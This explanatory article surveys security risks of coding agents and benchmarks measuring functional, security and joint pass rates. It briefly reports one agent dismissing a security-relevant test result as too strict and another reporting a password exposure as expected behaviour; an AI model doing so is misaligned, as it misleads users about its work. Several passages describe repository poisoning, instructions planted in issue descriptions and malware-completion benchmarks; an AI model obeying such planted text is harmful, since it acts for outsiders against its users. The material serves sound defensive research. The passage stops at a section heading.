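# Security risks of coding agents in multi-file codebases, and how attack success is measured

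## How coding agents work on a repository, and three meanings of a successful attack

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a programming task. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a repository, which is the full set of a project's files, including its build scripts, tests and usually its change history. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines in the file a programmer had open. An agent starts from a request in ordinary language, looks for the relevant files itself, and may change a dozen of them before it reports back.

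The security risks that come with this reach differ widely. An agent can write vulnerable code that an attacker later exploits, copy a flaw from one part of a project to another, follow an instruction that an outsider left in a file, or complete a piece of malware at its user's request. Researchers often report results on these risks as an "attack success rate" (successful attacks divided by attempts), so two percentages with that label may count quite different events.

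### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and permissions, and turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the working folder and its restrictions, and finally the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

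For a typical request, the agent searches file names and contents for words related to the task, reads the most promising files, edits one or more of them, builds the project, runs its tests, reads the errors, edits again, and describes the change in a final message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes gathering context, acting and verifying as phases that blend together. Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests of one authentication file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The loop ends with a turn that contains only text.

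Models often stop when the tests pass, so a property that no test covers has little effect on that decision unless the model raises it unprompted. Permission settings do not fill that gap. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves file edits and shell commands, and in its auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that look risky. Both settings concern what the agent does to the machine, so a new function that leaves out a security check counts as an ordinary file edit.

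Everything the agent reads is added to the same prompt as the user's request. Codex gives each message a role that signals how much weight it should carry, but the model still receives a project's README, an error log and the user's words as one sequence of text. An instruction in a file can therefore influence what the model does next.

### Code spread over many files

A model's context window limits how much text it can handle in one call. Many repositories are far larger than that, so an agent has to work from a selection of the code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The median project in its collection has 507 files and 70,000 lines of code, and the largest has about 37 million lines. When the window fills up during a long task, Claude Code replaces older conversation with a summary, and Anthropic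 warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

Which files an agent selects to read matters for security because a safeguard, the code that enforces a rule, is often in a different file from the code that needs it. For example, a web application might have a function in a separate file that checks whether an invoice belongs to the person asking, and every page that shows an invoice calls this function first. A user asks an agent to add a page that exports invoices as a spreadsheet. The agent finds the database code and some existing spreadsheet code, reads both, and writes a page that follows them. It never opens the file with the ownership check, because neither the request nor the code it has read mentions that file. The new page works in normal use, but anyone who changes the invoice number in the address can export another person's invoice.

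A reviewer who reads only the changed file may also miss this, since every line in it does what it should and the problem is a missing line. The missing code can be short, as the median vulnerability fix in Wu and colleagues' collection touched 18 lines in a single file. But an agent that can search the whole project at least has a chance of finding the ownership check and calling it, unlike an assistant that sees only the open file.

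### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

Security specialists distinguish a type of mistake from its occurrence in a particular program. MITRE, which publishes the standard catalogue of such mistakes, defines a weakness in its *CWE Glossary* as a condition in software or hardware that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to read or alter data they should not have access to, or to make a system unavailable. An exploit is the input or script that does this, and a proof-of-concept exploit triggers the vulnerability and shows its effect.

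CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a numbered list of weakness classes that, according to MITRE's *About CWE*, is updated three to four times a year. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a register of individual, publicly recorded vulnerabilities, each with its own number. Path traversal, the weakness in the example below, is CWE-22. Hundreds of products could have this weakness, each with its own CVE number.

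The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) widen the definition of a vulnerability to include conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Implicit policies account for much of the difficulty with coding agents. Few people who ask for an import feature specify that imported files must stay in their own folder, though they would be alarmed if the files ended up elsewhere.

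The CVE Program advises against recording a condition that has no security impact, so the same weakness can be a vulnerability in one program and harmless in another. For example, an archive importer without checks is harmless if it only opens archives that the company's own build script has just created. Researchers use the term "security oracle" for the procedure that decides whether code counts as vulnerable. Some oracles detect the weakness, while others demonstrate the exploit.

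### An importer that works and can be exploited

Wu and colleagues mention a document importer as a case that functional tests cannot catch. Suppose a user asks an agent for a feature that accepts an uploaded archive, such as a ZIP file, and unpacks it into a folder called "imports". The agent writes a loop that joins the folder's name to the name of each entry in the archive and writes the entry's contents to the resulting path.

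Functional tests check whether the code does what the user asked. Here they might upload four archives, one with three documents, one with subfolders, one empty and one damaged. The documents arrive where they should, the damaged archive produces an error message, and every test passes.

However, whoever makes the archive chooses the names of its entries. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes path traversal as a weakness in which a program builds a file path from outside input without neutralising elements that have a special meaning, such as the notation for "go up one folder". An attacker who puts that notation into an entry's name can make the joined path lead out of "imports", and the importer will write the file there even though its code passed all the functional tests. If the file replaces part of a program, the attacker may be able to run code on the server. If it replaces important data, the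 service may stop working.

The fix takes a few lines of code. The program resolves each path to its final form and writes the file only if the result is still inside "imports". MITRE distinguishes a missing protection, which the developer never attempted, from an incorrect one, and there are many ways to get path traversal protection wrong. For example, if the code checks that a path begins with the permitted folder's name before resolving it, a path that starts in that folder and then leads out of it will pass.

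Path traversal has affected real products. CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-22*, a copy of MITRE's entry, lists CVE-2020-4053, in which a package manager for the Kubernetes server platform let a malicious plugin archive copy a file outside the intended directory. Path traversal is also the most frequent class in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, with 18 of the 150 scenarios.

Wu and colleagues followed one run from start to finish on another import service, which had a different weakness. Kimi-K3, running in Claude Code, had to rewrite a deleted Java file that reads structured data from an uploaded archive. It read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line class, compiled the project, and wrote its own tests, which grew from 27 checks to 33 after it found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests, because Kimi-K3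 had used the data parser in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file control what kinds of program object the parser creates. Claude Fable 5 (also in Claude Code) and GPT-5.6-Sol (in Codex) used the parser's safe mode for the same task and passed every test. Kimi-K3's extra testing improved how the file handled damaged input, but none of its work addressed hostile input.

Security tests alone would also mislead, because an agent that writes nothing leaves no importer to attack and so passes all of them. Wu and colleagues therefore rank models by the joint pass rate, the share of all tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests.

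### Introduced, propagated and inherited flaws

The archive importer could have become vulnerable in several ways. If the agent wrote the unpacking loop itself and left out the check, it introduced the flaw. But the project may already have had an importer for visual themes that also lacked the check, and the agent may have read it, assumed it showed the project's usual style, and written the new importer the same way. This is vulnerability propagation, in which a new flaw follows an insecure pattern already in the repository. The project then has two vulnerabilities, and fixing the older one does not fix the newer one.

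An inherited flaw existed before the agent started work. It may be in an old module that the agent's code relies on, or in an outside package that does the unpacking. The CVE Program counts a flaw in code shared by several products as one vulnerability, with one number. A flaw in a package should be fixed there, and projects that use the package then need the updated version.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. For example, some archive packages leave the calling programmer to check entry names. The CVE rules offer a workable test for such cases. If there is a secure way to use another product's functionality, each implementation that fails to use it has its own vulnerability. Otherwise, there is a single vulnerability in the shared product. By that test, an agent that ignores a package's safe option has introduced a vulnerability.

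The distinction between introducing a vulnerability and copying one is less clear when a model reproduces code from memory. Security experts on Wu and colleagues' team audited 20 failed runs for each of six models. They found that GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's published code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model. Such a flaw counts as introduced because it did not come from the repository the agent was working in.

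Propagation is also hard to establish for any single flaw, since an agent that wrote an unchecked importer next to another one might have forgotten the check anyway. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) handles this by comparing variants of the same repository that differ only in whether the related code is secure. Propagation has occurred if the agent's new code passes security tests less often beside insecure code than beside secure code or in a baseline version. This difference in pass rates can show that insecure surroundings lower security on average, but it doesn't identify which flaws the agent copied.

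### Who attacks, and what counts as success

The discussion so far has assumed an honest user and an attacker who appears only after the code is finished. Much of the literature on attacks against coding agents makes different assumptions.

| Setting | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Nobody while the agent writes the code | Input to the finished product | An exploit works against the product |
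| Hostile outsider | Someone other than the user, while the agent works | Files, tickets or web pages that the agent reads | The agent acts for the outsider |
| Malicious user | The user | The request, and often the starting files | The agent writes harmful code |

Wu and colleagues' benchmark covers ordinary use. The task descriptions never mention security, the agent gets one attempt with no human involved, and the attack is a hidden test run afterwards.

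When the attacker is an outsider, the success of an attack may not depend on the quality of the agent's code. *Repository poisoning* means planting content in a project's files so that an agent that reads or runs them does what the attacker wants. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) studies how the user's task and phrasing affect such attacks. In that study, the planted command sends simulated data to a mock server that stands in for the attacker's. The attack would still count as successful if the agent wrote a flawless feature during the same run.

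Studies differ in what they assume an attacker can do. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) assumes a developer without specialist security knowledge who lets the agent run in a fully permissive mode. Hostile content reaches the agent through web pages, repository files or third-party skills, which are add-on packages for agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who cannot change the project's files but can write instructions in a comment or in the description of a GitHub issue (a ticket). The attacker then relies on the repository's owner, who may suspect nothing, to apply the tag that starts the agent.

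The same work considers an attacker who does own a repository and uses it to gain access to the servers that host the assistant. This attacker is a kind of malicious user, but wants access to someone else's machines and doesn't need a harmful program, so the case doesn't fit any of the rows above very well.

The standard example of the malicious-user case is JAWS-Bench, a benchmark from *Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The attacker can only write the request and put files in the workspace, and cannot alter the agent, its tools or the underlying model. The workspace is empty, holds one unfinished malicious file, or holds a malicious project of several files with the body of one function removed. A second language model judges whether the result could cause harm, and its verdicts determine the attack success rate. Saha and colleagues check separately whether the code parses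 and runs, so a program that crashes immediately can still count as a successful attack.

A result from one setting is weak evidence about another. An agent that refused every request would never help a malicious user, but it would fail every functional test in ordinary use. Following text closely helps an agent implement an honest specification, but it makes the agent easier to attack when a stranger wrote part of that text. Even the term "vulnerability" does not apply in every setting. The CVE Program forbids its members to classify general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so ransomware that an agent completes on request may contain none. *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), accordingly left out studies of malware writing and other misuse unless they also aimed to make code more secure.

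A single incident can still involve more than one setting. An outsider's planted text might tell the agent to remove the path check from the importer, and the agent might comply. A study of hostile outsiders could record a success when the agent made the edit, whereas a study of ordinary use would not record one until an archive had written a file outside its folder.

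## Code that works but leaves out a defence

In ordinary use, an agent may leave the path check out of an archive importer because the request did not mention it. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reports an early measurement of this problem in a preview version of GitHub Copilot, an older assistant that only suggested lines of code. The researchers prepared 89 short, unfinished programs, each of which could be completed with simple code that worked but contained a particular weakness, and requested up to 25 completions for each. They checked the results with CodeQL, a static analyser (a tool that searches source code for risky patterns without running it), where they could, and inspected the rest by hand. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

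The researchers picked situations in which a mistake was likely, so that figure is not an error rate for Copilot's code in general. They did not check whether the programs worked, so a useless program without the weakness counted as a good result. They also left out weaknesses that a reader can recognise only by looking at other files, and these are a large part of the problem in a repository.

### From a past vulnerability to a task

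Newer benchmarks take their tasks from the version histories of real projects. When developers fix a vulnerability, the history contains the code from just before and just after the fix, and often the tests they added to stop the flaw from returning. Benchmark builders can take the version before the fix, remove the affected code, and have an agent write a replacement without telling it about the original vulnerability.

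*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from Python projects. (Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and accepting the agent's code with little review.) One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose developers had fixed a function that compares a typed password with the stored one. Zhao and colleagues went back to the version before the fix and had a coding agent delete the function. In a second run, the agent wrote a feature request for the missing code, and in a third, it compared that request line by line with the fixed version. If the fixed code did anything the request didn't call for, the process started again with a larger deletion. The functional tests are those the project already had, and the security tests came with the fix.

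Before accepting a task, the team ran the functional and security tests on three versions of the project. With the code missing, both sets had to fail. The old, vulnerable code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code had to pass both. These runs show that the security tests detect the flaw and that a solution exists, but not that the tests accept every safe solution. People therefore also reviewed the security tests and loosened those that fitted only one implementation.

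Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent harness, wrote a working version of the Django function that returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The developers' fixed version does some dummy work in that case, so every reply takes about the same time. Without that work, an attacker can find out which usernames exist by timing the replies. A functional test that checks only the content of the replies will not detect the omission.

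The Last Secure Code Benchmark, from October 2026, follows the same plan but varies how much code is missing. Wu and colleagues took 115 of its 150 vulnerabilities from public CVE records. Security experts wrote the other 35 as Java applications, using flaws from their own companies' code. Each vulnerability became three tasks:

- In a function task, the agent fills in the function or functions that contained the flaw. The median amount of missing code is 94 lines.
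- In a file task, it rewrites the affected files completely (480 lines).
- In a repository task, it rebuilds a larger part of the source code from a general description (2,480 lines).

The repository task often covers only part of a repository. The builders removed a project's entire source only where it had fewer than 8,000 lines, as in 68 of the 150 scenarios. In nine others, the repository task covers no more than the file task.

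In one scenario, a service attaches storage by running a system command. At all three scopes, the description specifies what the command must do but not how the program should start it. The way the program starts the command determines whether an attacker can inject their own.

Careless wording in a description like this could reveal the fix or push the agent towards the flaw. Qwen3.8-Max drafted the descriptions with access to the vulnerable project and the tests but not the fix. A reviewing agent with access to the fix, and then five security experts, checked that every clause was true of both the vulnerable and the fixed version. The builders also removed the change history and other files from which an agent could have copied the answer.

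### Functional, security and joint pass rates

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks. Its code passes every functional test on F of them, every security test on S, and both sets of tests on B. The functional pass rate is F/N, the security pass rate is S/N and the joint pass rate is B/N. Some authors also report B/F, the share of working solutions that also pass every security test.

The results for Claude Fable 5 cover 450 tasks. Its code passed both the functional and the security tests on 113 tasks, only the functional tests on 297, only the security tests on one, and neither on 39. Its functional pass rate was therefore 91.1% (410/450), its security pass rate 25.3% (114/450), and its joint pass rate 25.1% (113/450). Of the 410 tasks where its code passed the functional tests, it also passed the security tests on 113, so B/F was 27.6%.

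The security pass rate is not a reliable score by itself, because empty code can pass. Wu and colleagues reduced this effect by requiring their security tests to reach the running program. When they checked with a dummy agent that changed nothing, it still passed the security tests in a few candidate tasks, mostly because the service could not start, and they dropped those tasks. Because code that lacks a feature usually fails these tests, Claude Fable 5's security and joint rates are almost equal. The two rates can differ widely when a test only checks whether the program crashes.

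B/F has a different problem, because each agent is judged on a different set of tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max have nearly the same B/F, at 24.5% and 24.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced working code for far fewer tasks, so its joint rate is 18.0% against 22.0%. A user who asks for a feature cares about the joint rate. B/F is more useful for testing whether agents get more careful as they get more capable, but only if it is calculated on tasks that all the agents completed.

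Papers in this literature can use the same label for different metrics, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Wu and colleagues use "SecPass" for the security pass rate, while Zhao and colleagues use it for the joint pass rate.

### Six agents on 450 tasks

Wu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex (version 0.154.0) and the other five models in Claude Code (version 2.1.143). Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 turns per task and no network access. All figures in the table are percentages. The last three columns split the joint rate by scope, with 150 tasks per scope.

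| Model | Functional | Security | Joint | Joint, function tasks | Joint, file tasks | Joint, repository tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 23.8 | 21.3 | 24.7 | 17.3 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 19.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
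| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 19.3 |

The difference between the functional and joint columns is the share of tasks where the code works but is still vulnerable. For every model, that is more than half of all tasks. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.6-Sol by two tasks out of 450, with one attempt at each task, so the ranking at the top means little. Kimi-K3 has the highest functional rate but the lowest joint rate. The team's security experts audited failed runs and found that Kimi-K3 treated the task description as a complete list of what to do. When its own tests turned up something odd about security, it sometimes concluded that the test was too strict.

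Longer runs did not produce safer code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest turns per task, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 used about twice as many and secured fewer tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol's turn count is hard to compare because Codex counts steps differently. For most models, secure attempts took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones. This suggests that the agents mostly included or omitted the defence while writing the code, and did not look for flaws afterwards.

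Different models secured different tasks. The best single model secured 113, while 198 (44.0%) were secured by at least one of the six models and only 19 by all six. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's work. This may well help, but they did not test it, and the 44.0% comes from picking the right model for each task after seeing the results.

These figures do not mean that three quarters of the code people get from agents is vulnerable. Each scenario is based on a mistake a developer really made, and for the CVE-based ones Wu and colleagues took the hardest candidates first, meaning those whose fixes touched many files and lines in a large project. There is also no human baseline, so it is unclear whether a programmer given the same neutral description would do better.

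### More code to write, but not always less security

Functional rates fell as scope grew, from 93.3% to 88.7% for Claude Fable 5 and from 84.0% to 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe the joint rate as flat or rising from function tasks to repository tasks for every model. Their figures support this for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, and roughly for Qwen3.8-Max, but the joint rate fell by 2.7 percentage points for GLM-5.3 and by 6.7 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

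DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop in joint rate seems to come from code that did not work. On the 75 scenarios where it passed the functional tests at all three scopes, its joint rate was 24.0% for function tasks and 26.7% for repository tasks. On the 52 scenarios where all six models produced working code at every scope, GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate still rose from 23.1% (12 scenarios) to 42.3% (22 scenarios).

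Wu and colleagues offer a possible reason. An agent that builds a whole module chooses how data moves through it and where to check that data, while an agent that fills a gap works within existing code that fits the original vulnerable version. This plausible guess matches other evidence that insecure surrounding code makes new code less secure, but the benchmark did not vary the surrounding code separately from the amount of code the agent wrote.

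Success at one scope was a poor guide to success at another. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 scenarios at least once, but only 18 (12% of all scenarios) at all three scopes. Kimi-K3 did so for three scenarios. An agent that reliably understood a danger should avoid it regardless of how much of the file it has to write.

### Local checks and unstated policies

The type of weakness made more difference than the choice of model. Wu and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 24 CWE classes into eight families. The rates below are percentages pooled across all six models and all three scopes.

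| Weakness family | Scenarios | Typical defence | Functional | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | Check that data exists and fits before using it | 77.5 | 34.3 |
| Path and file handling | 24 | Keep files inside the permitted folder | 89.4 | 24.3 |
| Injection | 40 | Keep outside input from becoming part of a command | 86.4 | 23.9 |
| Deserialisation | 7 | Limit which program objects uploaded data can create | 96.8 | 19.0 |
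| Access control | 24 | Check who is asking | 91.7 | 18.3 |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | Reject malformed or excessive input | 85.4 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses | 89.7 | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | 8 | Withhold secret data | 88.2 | 0.7 |

Of the eight families, memory safety has the lowest functional rate but the highest joint rate. The lowest joint rates are 0.7% for information exposure (one success in 144 attempts) and 2.4% for request forgery (three in 126). These two families have only seven or eight scenarios each, so the exact percentages could easily shift, but all six models did badly on both.

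A case from libheif, an image library, shows why memory safety ranks highest. Some HEIF images are assembled from others, and the missing function had to follow the references from one image to the next. A malformed file may contain no references. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list of references is empty, which is the check that the vulnerable version lacked. Programmers normally write such loops this way, and the record of the model's run contains no discussion of the danger. Five of the six models passed all the tests. GPT-5.6-Sol took the first item without checking that there was one, as the original code had done, and the program crashed on malformed files.

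In LocalAI, an application for running language models, the missing code fetched whatever an address pointed to, including files on the server itself. All six models wrote code that worked out where the file was and read it. The developers' fix adds one check that the file is inside LocalAI's model folder. This check is no harder to write than the one in libheif, but to know that it is needed, an agent has to consider who will supply the addresses and which files those people should not see. GPT-5.6-Sol tested its code with its own sample files, but they were all inside the permitted folder.

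Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well and do not anticipate how others will use it. The storage service described earlier is a partial exception. Claude Fable 5 passed the command's arguments as a separate list, which prevents injection, and noted unprompted that this was to stop stored values from injecting commands. Three other models also passed the arguments as a list. So agents do sometimes consider attackers, at least when the danger is well known and the defence is a standard way of writing the line.

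Familiarity seems to matter even among vulnerabilities of the same family. The agents avoided operating-system command injection in 34.7% of attempts, but they avoided code injection, in which outside input runs as part of the program, in only 4.9%.

The information-exposure result is weaker evidence than the request-forgery one. In one task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, the agent had to restore a group of settings that included a password. All six models formatted the password like the settings next to it, and it then appeared in reports that users publish. Claude Fable 5 checked the rebuilt program and reported the exposure as expected behaviour. However, the task description stated that this group of settings appears in those reports, and the developers' fix hides both fields in the group. An agent could reasonably have read the description as a request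 to show them, though a careful engineer would still have questioned including a password.

Models secured 30.0% of tasks in C and 10.4% in PHP, but the ranking by programming language adds little because the benchmark was not designed to separate language from weakness type. The C scenarios are nearly all about memory safety, while the PHP ones mostly involve injection, access control and file handling.

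### A one-sentence reminder

If agents know how to write the missing defences, a reminder should lead them to include some. Wu and colleagues reran four of the six models on all 450 tasks, adding a sentence to the end of each task that told the agent to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities as well as functional.

GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose by 21.5 points, from 24.7% to 46.2%. GLM-5.3's rose by 16.9 points to 38.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max's rose by 15.6 points to 37.6%. The functional rates of these three models changed by at most 2.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate rose by only 1.1 points, and its functional rate fell by 3.2 points. The team did not rerun Claude Fable 5 or Kimi-K3.

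The reminder did not name a weakness or explain a defence. So on roughly a fifth of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol already had what it needed to write secure code but did not use it until reminded. More than half of its attempts still failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to missing knowledge of secure coding, though an agent may also know a defence well and not realise that a particular feature needs it. The breakdown by weakness family suggests that this explains some of the failures. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation, but stayed close to zero on request forgery and on information exposure, where a reminder to write secure code does not tell an agent which data is secret.

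Earlier experiments found smaller gains. Zhao and colleagues' standard SusVibes setup already included a general security reminder, and they tested two stronger prompts with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. The first had the agent choose likely weaknesses from a list, then write the code with those in mind. It raised the joint rate from 11.8% to 14.5% but lowered the functional rate from 57.0% to 50.0%. The second named the exact type of weakness in the task, which brought the joint rate to 15.1%, with a functional rate of 55.4%. The gains in the joint rate amount to five or six of the benchmark's 186 tasks.

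The agent was not good at predicting which weakness a task would involve. It chose about seven weakness types per task, when the true number was usually one, and still missed the right one in a third or more of cases. These poor predictions would not explain why telling the agent the weakness helped so little. *RealSec-bench* (2026), a study of five models working on real repositories, reports a similar result for general security guidelines. They often led to code that did not compile, and they did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities.

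The most likely explanation for the difference is the age of the models. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, and GPT-5.6-Sol is more than a year newer. A stronger model may be able to act on a vague instruction without breaking the feature. But the studies also used different tasks, tests and harnesses, and nobody has compared old and new models using the same reminder.

### How the other benchmarks compare

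The best results on four other benchmarks built from past vulnerabilities range from 12.9% to 53.5%, and one of these benchmarks has no joint rate. The results differ partly because the agents differ and partly because the benchmarks define a task differently.

SusVibes has 186 Python tasks covering 79 weakness types, and each task requires an average of 175 lines of code from the agent. Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent had the highest rate of solutions that were both working and secure, at 12.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet in the same harness had the highest rate of working solutions, at 57.0%, but 79.3% of those were vulnerable.

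Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed *SecureVibeBench* to put the agent where the human developer was when the flaw was introduced. They objected to starting from the version just before the fix, because by then the flaw may have been in the project for a long time and the code around it has changed. To find the starting point, they traced the lines changed by the fix back to an earlier change, then ran a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that the flaw was present after that change and absent before it. Of 4,993 candidate vulnerabilities, 254 passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks in C and C++.

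Each task is a requirement of about 200 words, and the human solutions average 42.5 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent did best, with a joint rate of 23.8% and a functional rate of 46.7%. Chen and colleagues are stricter than the others in that they do not count code as secure if it withstands the exploit but triggers a new warning from a static analyser. About half of the warnings they checked by hand were false alarms. Only 4.9% of attempts were rejected for this reason, so the rule cannot account for much of the low score.

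*SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren and colleagues, 2026) sets a narrower task, in which the agent completes a missing part of a single C or C++ function and can read the rest of the project. It has 318 such tasks from 27 projects. OpenAI's o3 in the OpenHands harness did best, with 53.5% of its solutions passing both the functional and security tests. Its security pass rate alone was 67.9%, which overstates its performance because 46 of the 318 solutions passed the security test but failed the functional ones.

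Shen and colleagues also tested models without a harness, giving each one the five most relevant functions from the project. GPT-5 did best at 39.3%, and o3 dropped to 32.4%. Searching the project and running commands helps with function more than with security. GPT-5 scored 25.5 points higher on the functional tests in OpenHands than it did alone, and 4.7 points higher on the security tests. The most common flaw in o3's working code was a missing check, such as whether a position lies within a word before reading it. Agents get this kind of local defence right most often, but they still often leave it out.

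The first version of *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) differs from the other studies. It tested 26 models and no agents. A search program picked the related files, and the model wrote a change in one go. The 120 tasks consist of 40 real cases and 80 reworded or restructured variants of them. Half are in PHP, and the rest are in Python, Go, JavaScript and Java. A change counts as secure if a static analyser finds fewer problems than before. It meets the "quality" standard if it can be applied and passes basic checks such as correct syntax, so nobody ran the code to see if it worked.

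The published score is 60% security, 30% quality and 10% stability, which measures how little a model's results vary over three runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total, 63.01, with 46.72 for security. (The paper's introduction gives the top total as 52.79, which does not match its results table.) A version of Qwen3 had the best security score, 48.03. A model can gain points by failing consistently. Because o3 failed almost every time, it scored 0.36 on both security and quality but 98.91 on stability, which accounted for nearly all of its total of 10.22.

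| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Best result | Functional rate of the same agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | 450 | Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP, Go | 25.1% joint (Claude Fable 5, Claude Code) | 91.1% |
| SusVibes | 186 | Python | 12.9% joint (Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent) | 37.1% |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | C, C++ | 23.8% joint (Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent) | 46.7% |
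| SecRepoBench | 318 | C, C++ | 53.5% joint (OpenAI o3, OpenHands) | 76.4% |
| A.S.E, first version | 120 | PHP, Python, Go, JavaScript, Java | 63.01 out of 100, weighted score (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no agent) | Not measured |

The benchmarks in this table differ in difficulty, so their results should not be read as a history of progress or a ranking of agents. SecureVibeBench and SecRepoBench both draw on ARVO, a public collection of reproducible flaws in C and C++ projects, and they tested some of the same combinations of agent and model. GPT-5 in OpenHands had a joint rate of 51.3% on SecRepoBench and 17.1% on SecureVibeBench, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands had 43.7% and 19.0%. Much of the gap comes from whether the code works at all. On SecRepoBench, these two combinations passed the functional tests on 79.6% and 73.9% of tasks, while on SecureVibeBench OpenHands averaged about 38%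 over the five models it ran with. SecRepoBench asks the agent to fill a hole in one function, given a description of the missing code, which is much easier than SecureVibeBench's task of implementing a 200-word requirement in a project with thousands of files.

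## Insecure code copied from elsewhere in the repository

Wu and colleagues suspected that existing code influences what agents write, but their benchmark did not vary that code. Suppose a project's importer for visual themes lacks a path check, and an agent adds a document importer that also lacks one. The agent may have followed the older file, or it might have left out the check even if the folder had been empty. Either could produce the same code, so reading it afterwards does not show which happened.

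Researchers can estimate how much similar code elsewhere in a repository affects the security of an agent's code, on average, by preparing two versions of the repository that work equally well in normal use and differ only in whether the similar code is secure. They give the agent the same request in both versions and run the same exploit against the resulting code. They repeat this several times per version because a model's output varies between runs. Adding a third version without any similar code shows how much of the difference comes from the insecure example making the agent's code less secure, and how much from the secure example making it more secure.

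Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich made this comparison in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), using newly written web services and real C and C++ projects. The headline effects in the two settings differ by a factor of ten.

### Web services that share a folder

In the web setting, the repository is a folder of small services, such as a mail-merge tool or a task board. The agent must write a new service from a detailed specification. The 96 tasks cover 24 specifications, each in four programming frameworks. Up to five finished services are in neighbouring folders, and the new service does not depend on any of them.

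The team designed the neighbours to differ only in security. They had models write each service, repaired it until it passed all its functional tests, and prepared one patch per type of weakness. The neighbour is secure with all the patches applied, and without them it still works but has flaws such as path traversal, SQL injection (outside input that changes a database query) or poorly protected passwords. In the main runs, every neighbour shared at least one possible type of weakness with the service the agent had to write.

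Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code (version 2.1.228) and GPT-5.6-Sol in Codex (0.147.0), with three attempts per task. Compared with an otherwise empty folder, insecure neighbours lowered the joint pass rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM-5.3. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, ranging from 1.4 for GLM-5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6-Sol. The harm from insecure neighbours is small, averaging about ten of 288 attempts per agent, but it appeared in all three agents.

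Further runs suggest that the agents pick up particular practices from neighbouring services, and that general carelessness is an unlikely explanation. When the neighbours had only weaknesses that could not occur in the new service, the effect was small and its direction varied by agent. When the team made the neighbours insecure in a single respect, the new services mostly became weaker in that same respect. This effect was largest for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser). Going from one neighbour to five increased both the harm and the benefit.

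### Gaps in real C and C++ projects

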